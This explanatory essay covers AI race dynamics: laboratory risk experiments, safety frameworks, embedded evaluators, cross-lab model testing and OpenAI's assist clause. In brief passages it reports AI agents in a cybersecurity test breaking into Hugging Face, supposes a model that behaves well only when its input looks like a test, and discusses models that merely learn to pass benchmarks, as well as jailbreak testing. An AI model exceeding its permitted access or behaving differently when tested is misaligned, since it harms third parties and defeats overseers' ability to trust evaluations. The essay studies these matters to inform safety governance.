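The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and being one step behind raised them. This would fit with people gambling to catch up and playing safe to protect a lead, and people in earlier contest experiments also took more risks when they were unlikely to win. But the effect is barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant (p = 0.113) in another that leaves out each player's opening move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Cause and effect are hard to separate here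 because Unsafe moves put people ahead, so habitual risk-takers end up in the lead more often, which may hide any caution that a lead brings.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) returned to the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a study mainly of how AI models play the game. They also found that people responded strongly to their rival's last move and took more risks when behind, but this is not an independent check because both original researchers are co-authors. They sorted the players into four rough types. Half opened aggressively and then mirrored their rival, 39% started cautiously, about 6% mostly kept doing whatever they were doing, and only about 6% raced to catch up. Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

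To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han added to the evolutionary model a fourth strategy, which plays Unsafe first and then copies the rival. When players reliably imitate successful players, Always Unsafe takes over at a maximum risk of 10%, the new strategy at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Conditionally Safe does well at 90% because it stays half a step behind a reckless rival for the whole race, so it never wins but also never faces a setback.

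This version of the model predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time in the three groups, which is nothing like what people did. To match the data, the researchers had to make imitation very noisy, so that a player who compares earnings with someone making 50 units more copies them only 62% of the time. The model then reproduces the modest drop between the 10% group and the other two. But players would choose Unsafe about half the time anyway if all four strategies were equally common, so the fit is weak evidence that people use these particular strategies.

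### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the race experiment, a setback hurts only the winner, whereas the AI disasters people fear most would hurt everyone. Economists who study climate change have tested games in which a disaster hurts every player.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The €0.10 chips could only bring the group to 100, so avoiding the loss required an average of 15 chips per member. Before buying, everyone proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

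Ten groups played this version. Thirty more played versions in which a spinning wheel set the size of the loss, the threshold or both after everyone had bought their chips.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

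Students in the last two versions had as much to fear as the others, but each had less reason to act on that fear. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is on course to reach it exactly. A student who buys one chip fewer saves €0.95 (the €1 price minus the €0.05 return) but loses €15, so nobody is tempted. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the group is on course for 200, which is certain to be safe. Buying one chip fewer still saves €0.95, but it raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs that student €0.15 on average. The group as a whole loses, because the other nine students bear the extra risk too. Since every student has the same incentive to buy less, the uncertain threshold turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

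The same arithmetic shows how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the possible thresholds span 10 chips, buying one chip fewer adds 10 percentage points of risk, which costs €1.50, so it isn't worthwhile. If they span 20, the added risk costs only €0.75, so buying one fewer is worthwhile. The dividing line is a span of about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested ranges on both sides of that line. With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups eliminated the risk and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten groups ended in catastrophe.

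Students also kept their pledges less often as the threshold became more uncertain. With a known threshold, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. That fell to 80% for the range of 145 to 155, 55% for 140 to 160, and 18% for 100 to 200. Students facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the others but bought about half as many chips. Many explained afterwards that they had used proposals and pledges to get other people to contribute. Even so, groups seem to cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, according to a review of such experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

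Frontier developers don't know where their safety threshold is, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. If they behave like these students, general alarm about AI won't be enough to restrain them. Each can tell itself that one more increase in capability probably won't cause a disaster. Developers may not need to agree on how bad a disaster would be, since uncertainty about the loss did no harm in the experiment. But the loss there was never below €10, so the result is little evidence of how a developer who thinks there is no danger would behave.

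Better science might not reduce the uncertainty enough, so Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that don't depend on knowing where the natural threshold lies. One example is the trade restrictions that enforce the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. A similar approach for AI would need a measure of danger that developers could agree on and someone able to punish them for exceeding a set level.

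### From volunteers to companies

Of these results, people's tendency to respond to a rival's last move is the most likely to apply to companies, because many other experiments have found it too. But the players in the race saw that move immediately and exactly. A company sees its rivals' products and hears rumours about their unreleased models, so it may retaliate for a shortcut that its rival never took.

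The players' indifference between a 60% and a 90% maximum risk is less likely to carry over to AI developers. With £2 at stake, many players may not have bothered to work out the odds, but a company with billions at stake presumably would. The players also could not build a reputation, since the race lasted only about ten rounds and neither knew who the other was.

Companies can also talk to each other, sign contracts and admit inspectors, which the players in the race could not do. Talk alone may not help much, since the students' pledges did little good when the threshold was uncertain. Contracts and inspections might help more, but neither experiment tested them.

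Role-playing exercises give people more realistic roles. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) analyses *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which people play governments as well as AI developers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. According to Axios, one OpenAI scientist has warned that governments afraid of falling behind could come to tolerate catastrophic risks. The exercises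 can't show that falling behind makes anyone more reckless, because they have no control groups and participants probably arrived with their opinions already formed.

Neither laboratory game combines a prize for coming first with a disaster that hurts everyone. Players in the race could avoid all danger by losing, and players in the threshold game gained nothing by being ahead. A developer that lets a reckless rival win loses the prize and is still exposed to whatever the rival builds, so it has less reason to hold back than the players in either game.

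## Friendly competition: copying safety practices and testing each other's models

The players in those experiments could only choose how careful to be, but real developers can also show each other how, and some do. Friendly competition means competing on products while sharing safety work and copying one another's safety practices.

A developer might discover that its model behaves well only when its input looks like a test. An ordinary competitor would fix the problem quietly and advertise a safer model. A friendly competitor would also show its rivals how to look for the same problem in their models. It would still set its own prices, whereas members of a cartel would agree on what to charge for the repaired model.

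### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued for a "race to the top", in which one company's higher safety standard pushes its rivals to match it. The argument has four premises:

1. The company is near the frontier, because rivals have little reason to copy a company they aren't afraid of losing to.
2. Its safety practice is visible to rivals and to the public.
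3. Customers, staff or governments reward the practice.
4. Rivals copy the substance of the practice and not only its form.

The reward for care matters most if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma example, a company got 4 points if both companies were careful and 5 if it raced against a careful rival. A reward for care worth between 1 and 2 points would turn this into an assurance game, where trust can solve the problem. A reward above 2 points would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. Without any reward, rivals learn from a good example only that another company has slowed down.

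Staying near the frontier also has a drawback, because the company has to race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and created another frontier developer. An extra team usually makes disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The race to the top therefore has to improve the other companies' behaviour enough to make up for the extra competitor, and nobody has measured whether it does.

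### How safety frameworks spread

In a safety framework, a developer lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. It commits to test for them and to add safeguards if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks. A dozen companies had a framework by December 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, updated its comparison of the frameworks' common elements.

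This looks like a success for the race to the top, but some of these companies might have published frameworks without Anthropic's example. METR, then called ARC Evals, had developed the idea and was promoting it to the industry, and governments asked for the Seoul promises. Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI in 2023, but it was close enough to the frontier for other developers to take its example seriously, and anyone could read its policy. Its example at least showed that a developer could publish a framework and stay in business.

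Legislators provided the clearest reward by making some safety practices law. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In Europe, the AI Act imposes testing, mitigation and reporting duties on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, credits the Act with raising minimum safety standards in a coordinated way. Once a practice is law, a company that follows it has less reason to worry about rivals that don't. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of lead-free solder. Electronics makers had to use it to sell in the European Union, so none of them lost much by complying.

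### What the revisions weakened

Developers write their own frameworks and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the risks it tracks under its framework. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In a related reservation, Google's framework treats some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry because they do little good if only one company adopts them.

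Anthropic made the most striking change in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. It had originally promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the most demanding safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic still promises a delay, but only if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

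Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests often produced ambiguous results, which made it hard to show that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some safeguards its policy would have required for more capable models, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

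These are the reasons one would expect a careful company in an assurance game to give after losing confidence in its rivals. They also count against the race to the top, because rivals had copied the framework, but not in a way that made it safe for Anthropic to hold back. The tendency to match rivals can spread good practices, but it can also lead companies to abandon them, much as players in the race experiment tended to answer one Unsafe move with another.

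Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's promises, but it also made the company's work easier to check by introducing regular Risk Reports and outside reviews of some of them. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on AI that automates research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found the report's own evidence inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Readers of the report alone could not easily have known how weak the survey was.

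### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests miss much of the danger, because a model may cause harm inside the company months before release and the risk depends partly on how the company monitors it. Apollo cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose during development, long before a test of the final model could have caught it.

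In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including to its training process. Anthropic pledged to do this whatever its rivals do, in a statement quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

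The race to the top could hardly have started better. A leading company made a public and fairly specific commitment, and its closest rival promised to match it within days, though the details came later.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had started work on these terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the terms in detail. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, model architecture. It holds back the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, and it considers architecture especially damaging to leak and seldom relevant to risk.

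OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's and Transluce's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk team, with a few exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected safety tests |
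| Redactions | Information in categories fixed in advance; Anthropic decides what falls in them | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

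The last limit in the table is serious because the Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing, and problems of that kind are the main reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce will send all its findings, including those it can't publish, to the safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, so OpenAI's overseers will have a fuller picture than its rivals or the public.

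METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Transluce does. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment.

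Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to its employees. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This might well deter an employee who is worried about a manager. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

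OpenAI's programme is only a pilot, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes it as a pilot but insists that it does not meet the September pledge. He thinks it plausibly meets the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If he is right, OpenAI has so far come closer to meeting the government's standard than Anthropic's, which suggests that governments' expectations may influence developers more than a rival's example.

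OpenAI matched one valuable part of Anthropic's terms. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all tell the public how restrictions affected their work, so if they can't publish a finding, they can at least warn readers that something important is missing.

### How well the evaluators can check

METR has already used that right at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

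Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a wider scope than the fixed categories it had described in October. METR's staff had begun the work in August, before Amodei's pledge. They spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen of its employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

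By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR under terms that let the company block publication. Those reviewers worked only from a company report, while the later team saw internal data on computing power and staffing. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but the best evidence may also be the most useful to a competitor, so companies will want to keep much of it secret as long as they are racing.

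Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts such employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small, and notes that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

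The ties do not seem to have made METR lenient. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but 春夏冬 reports that they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can tell its evaluators to leave.

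Paying an evaluator creates a similar difficulty. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Neither exists yet, so Anthropic pays Accenture directly. A firm that hopes to keep such a valuable client has a reason to soften its criticism.

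Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic problem. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a safety benchmark may only have learned to do well on benchmarks. Financial auditors, by contrast, can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the figures should mean. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish the evidence itself, so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be. Until they do, even a company that wants to copy the substance of a rival's safety work may not be able to tell which parts are effective.

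### Joint work between rivals

The developers also work together directly. Their main standing body is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Felstead's 2025 list of members includes neither Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Taking part is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members share their most embarrassing failures or only the ones they expect others to discover anyway.

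OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's models (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, so that the tests would reveal more about the models' own behavior.

Anthropic mainly tested models in long simulated conversations that involved a difficult or high-stakes choice. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic found o3, which reasons at length before answering, generally better behaved than Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason this way, were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful projects. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against some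 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Each company published some results that were favorable to its rival, which makes the findings easier to believe. Testing each other's models could also reveal blind spots. Anthropic pointed out that designing such tests involves more choices than any single team can explore. A company that always tests its models in the same way may unintentionally train them to pass those particular tests.

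But the exercise covered only models that were already public, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. The scores are also a poor guide to which company's models were safer overall, because each company had more experience getting the best out of its own models than the other's. The companies also remained rivals. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety testing.

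An intermediary can examine models more closely than a rival can, because developers will show it secrets they would not show each other. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This let METR study the same kind of risk at four competitors within one month.

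Direct work between the three leading companies became public in September 2026, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said at a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. He compared this to the airline industry, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades, and said that collective safety mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption first. Kitson's account mentions no particular tests, data or deadlines, so the comparison is still mostly an aspiration. In aviation, government investigators establish the cause of a crash and publish it without needing the airline's consent.

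### Is this cooperation too cheap to matter?

A sceptic could still argue that these practices change very little. Felstead lists forms of collaboration that range from testing each other's models to pooling computing power and pausing development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Developers have mostly chosen the least demanding ones. A company can test a rival's old models, join the Forum and admit a few evaluators without delaying the training of its next model. The redactions at Anthropic show that competition still limits how much it will share. Such gestures could also make the industry look responsible enough to escape regulation, and Gyges suspects that embedding METR could serve that purpose.

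Defenders have two replies. The first is that shared safety work can affect the race even if nobody agrees to slow down, because faster safety research makes a safe pace easier to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This depends on the shared work speeding up safety research, and a few weeks of mutual testing probably did so only slightly.

The second reply is that small steps build the trust that larger agreements need. Askell and colleagues recommend this approach, but a step should build less trust the more likely a reckless company is to take it too. In the assurance game described earlier, a company should be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. Suppose it starts at 60%. If every careful rival and 90% of reckless ones would share their safety tests, seeing a rival share them should raise the company's confidence only to 62.5%, which isn't enough.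 If every careful rival but only 30% of reckless ones would let evaluators move freely inside the company, seeing a rival do that should raise confidence to 83%.

The percentages are invented, but they show why the terms of access matter. Sharing results on public models is easy for every company, so it reveals little about a company's intentions. Granting employee-like access reveals more because it is uncomfortable, and each restriction makes it more comfortable for a company with something to hide.

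Since 2025, cooperation has moved from tests of public models to METR's access to internal models at four companies, and then to the three-company work and the embedded teams. This order is consistent with the idea that small steps build trust and lead to larger ones. But the last two came just after the Hugging Face attack and the public alarm that followed, which may explain them better than trust does.

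Larger agreements would also need measurements that every party accepts. METR is well placed to supply them because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic requires the six-person team to keep its work separate from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder to compare the two companies in detail.

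The measurements are also still rough. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Suppose the developers had agreed to limit improvement to 1.5 times the earlier pace. METR's best estimate would put Anthropic well over the limit, but the lower figure would put it within the limit.

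## Should a project stop competing and help a rival with the same values?

Companies can share safety tests and admit evaluators while competing as hard as ever. OpenAI went further in its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles. It promised that if a rival with the same values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

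### What the assist clause requires

The assist clause covers any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI did not define "value-aligned", but the rest of the Charter suggests which values OpenAI had in mind: using AGI for everyone's benefit, avoiding undue concentrations of power, and putting a duty to humanity ahead of the interests of staff and investors. A rival could share all of these and still disagree with OpenAI about military contracts or open weights. The Charter gives no indication of how much disagreement would disqualify a rival.

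Being safety-conscious is a separate condition from having the same values. OpenAI promised to help only a project that meets both, so the promise would not cover a charity with admirable aims that tests its models carelessly, or a very careful company that intends to keep all the profits for its owners.

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI left the details of the commitment to "case-by-case agreements", but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply that test, someone would have to estimate the odds that a competitor's secret research will succeed. The rival must also be ahead of OpenAI. If the rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had a 70% chance, the rival would be close, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that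 the clause did not apply.

The Charter doesn't specify who makes these judgements. In practice, OpenAI's board and executives would make them, and they would be deciding whether to give up their own company's position. No outsider can declare that a rival qualifies, and OpenAI has no deadline for considering the question.

"Assist" could mean that OpenAI lends the rival its safety researchers, gives it computing power, hands over its research and models, or merges with it. "Stop competing" might mean closing the company, or training no new models while continuing to sell ChatGPT. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with little to sell, so these differences hardly mattered. Today it has investors, customers and enormous computing commitments, and merger law might forbid the most extensive forms of help.

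OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help could affect rivals long before OpenAI acted on it. A leading project that believed the promise could spend longer on safety, because it would expect one of its pursuers to start helping it. But the promise also gives rivals a reason to hurry, since OpenAI would help a project that got close to AGI early. A rival that hurried by neglecting safety wouldn't deserve that help, but OpenAI would have to be able to detect the neglect in order to withhold it.

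For some years the promise had legal backing. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes the former operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm, which gave the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, had argued for the promise, and keeping it was his top safety demand when Microsoft negotiated its 2019 investment, according to Tech Brew. But as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, according to press reporting that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman has said that he doesn't remember their argument about it. OpenAI could still have helped a rival in other ways, but it needed Microsoft's agreement to merge with one, which would have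 been the most complete form of help.

### What became of the promise

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the new statement OpenAI published on 26 April 2026, does not include the promise. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious safety problems. This is broader than the assist clause in that it could involve several developers at once and doesn't depend on one of them being ahead. But the statement doesn't specify what would trigger the collaboration or require anyone to stop competing.

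In the Euronews report *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) treated the omission as the end of the promise. OpenAI was less explicit. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but in his statement he didn't mention the assist clause or explain why it is missing. The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website, and in June it still contained the clause. OpenAI therefore has two statements of principle that don't match, and a rival would be unwise to rely on the older one.

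Some of OpenAI's critics argue that the trigger had already come by then, and their best evidence is Altman's own statements. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's plan to restructure, quotes him as saying in January 2025 that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term". That June, he wrote in a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the takeoff has started".

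The prediction did not meet the Charter's example when he made it. The presidential term ends in January 2029, so "probably" meant a better-than-even chance within four years. If the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance over four years is only a 29% chance over two. But anyone who still believed the prediction in December 2026 would think AGI had a better-than-even chance of arriving in little more than two years.

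Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, since its founders say they worry about the same dangers. But by Parekh's account the two companies' best public models are level, which would mean Anthropic is not about to build AGI "before we do", as the clause requires. That wording favours OpenAI, but the critics' view fits the clause's purpose better. OpenAI was worried about close races in 2018, and waiting for a rival to pull clearly ahead would mean racing through the most dangerous period.

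### The case for joining forces

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case for collaboration in *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected it to reduce haste, allow more investment in safety, lower the risk of violent conflict, let researchers share ideas about controlling AI, and spread the benefits more evenly.

He also argued that the partners would lose little by sharing, because the gains from a safe superintelligence would be so large that a small share could satisfy most of what people want. Suppose an owner would find a thousandth of the gains 90% as satisfying as all of them. A 50% chance of winning everything is then worth 0.5 to that owner, and an 80% chance of a thousandth is worth 0.72. The owner should accept the small share if collaboration raises the chance of success that much. The argument doesn't apply to people who always want more, and it works better for wealth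 than for control, because a thousand people can't each have the final say.

When the potential partners are companies that seem to share values, the argument needs five premises:

1. Fewer racers means less pressure to cut safety.
2. Partners who pool their leads gain time.
3. Safety researchers do better work together than in rival companies.
4. The partners' values are close enough for each to accept the other's success.
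5. Each partner can recognise this in the other.

The formal models mostly support the claim about the number of competitors, but a merger removes competitive pressure only between the partners. If two of five developers merge, three competitors remain, probably the ones whose values the partners like least.

Pooling leads is a stronger reason to merge. Suppose company A is two months ahead of B, and B is four months ahead of C. A can spend two months on extra safety work before B catches up. If A and B merge, the new company is six months ahead of C, even if the merger doesn't speed up its research. Both companies already had leads over C, but they couldn't use them fully for safety while racing each other. The merged company would still have to choose to spend the time on safety, and its investors might prefer that it extend its lead to nine months.

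Merged safety teams could read each other's unpublished results and study each other's models without lawyers deciding what to redact. The researchers might also think more alike and so miss more, which is a serious worry discussed further among the objections.

Helping can make sense even if the rival's values differ somewhat from the project's own. Suppose a follower has a 30% chance of overtaking the leader, and the winner of a race would have a 60% chance of building AGI safely. If the follower helps instead, the leader's chance of building it safely rises to 80%. The follower scores its own safe success as 1 and the leader's as v. Racing is then worth 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.7v) to the follower, and helping is worth 0.8v. Helping is better if v is above 0.47, so the follower should help even if it thinks the leader's success would be only half as good as its own. If helping would raise the leader's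 chance only to 65%, v has to be above 0.78.

The follower in this example knows how safe the leader is. People in real companies can agree entirely about what AGI should be for and still doubt each other's honesty or competence, and those doubts have shaped the industry.

### How distrust created more laboratories

Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers started OpenAI in 2015, partly so that Google would not be first. According to Courthouse News, Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI would not have existed if Google's co-founder Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who prefers people to digital life. The remark made Musk worry about Google's advantage in AI.

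Within two years the founders were arguing over who should control OpenAI. Altman testified that Musk pressed for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company Tesla, and wanted control to pass to his children when he died, as reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk says he was defending the original safety mission. Emails from 2017 support part of Altman's account. Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI's leaders and favoured Musk's plan, wrote that Tesla would solve the funding problem immediately. But two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, did not want Musk or anyone else to have control, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge's log of the trial.

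Musk left OpenAI, and in 2023 he started xAI. He later sued OpenAI for betraying its nonprofit mission, and the jury sided with OpenAI. Before the verdict, the judge pointed out that Musk, despite his warnings about AI's risks, was building a company "in the exact same space" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Anthropic came out of a different dispute. Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded it, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the verdict. *22nd November 2023* (Willison, 2023) quotes a press report in which three unnamed people say the founders left OpenAI after trying and failing to get the board to remove Altman. So the chief advocate of a promise to help other projects ended up leading a new competitor. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since the clause never required anyone to help a project they distrusted.

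The later laboratories fit the pattern less well. Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, had wanted Altman replaced for at least a year before the board fired him. But Sutskever testified that he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Mira Murati also criticised Altman's management in her testimony, but she had wanted him back after the firing, and her criticisms don't show why she started Thinking Machines Lab. Some founders just have an idea they want to try, and some also want recognition.

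Someone can sincerely want fewer companies competing to build AGI and still start another. Suppose a researcher thinks her employer has a 50% chance of building AGI safely if it is first. She thinks her own company would have a 25% chance of being first and, if it were, an 80% chance of building AGI safely. She accepts that an extra competitor would lower every company's chance of building it safely by 5 percentage points. If she leaves, she expects a safe outcome with probability 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 75%, or 52.5%. This is slightly higher than the 50% she expects if she stays, so she leaves to start the company.

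If the founder is right that she is more trustworthy than the people she left, the world is a little safer. If she is only as trustworthy as they are, the chance of a safe outcome has fallen to 45%. Three more founders who made the same mistake, each believing they were improving the odds, would lower it to 30%.

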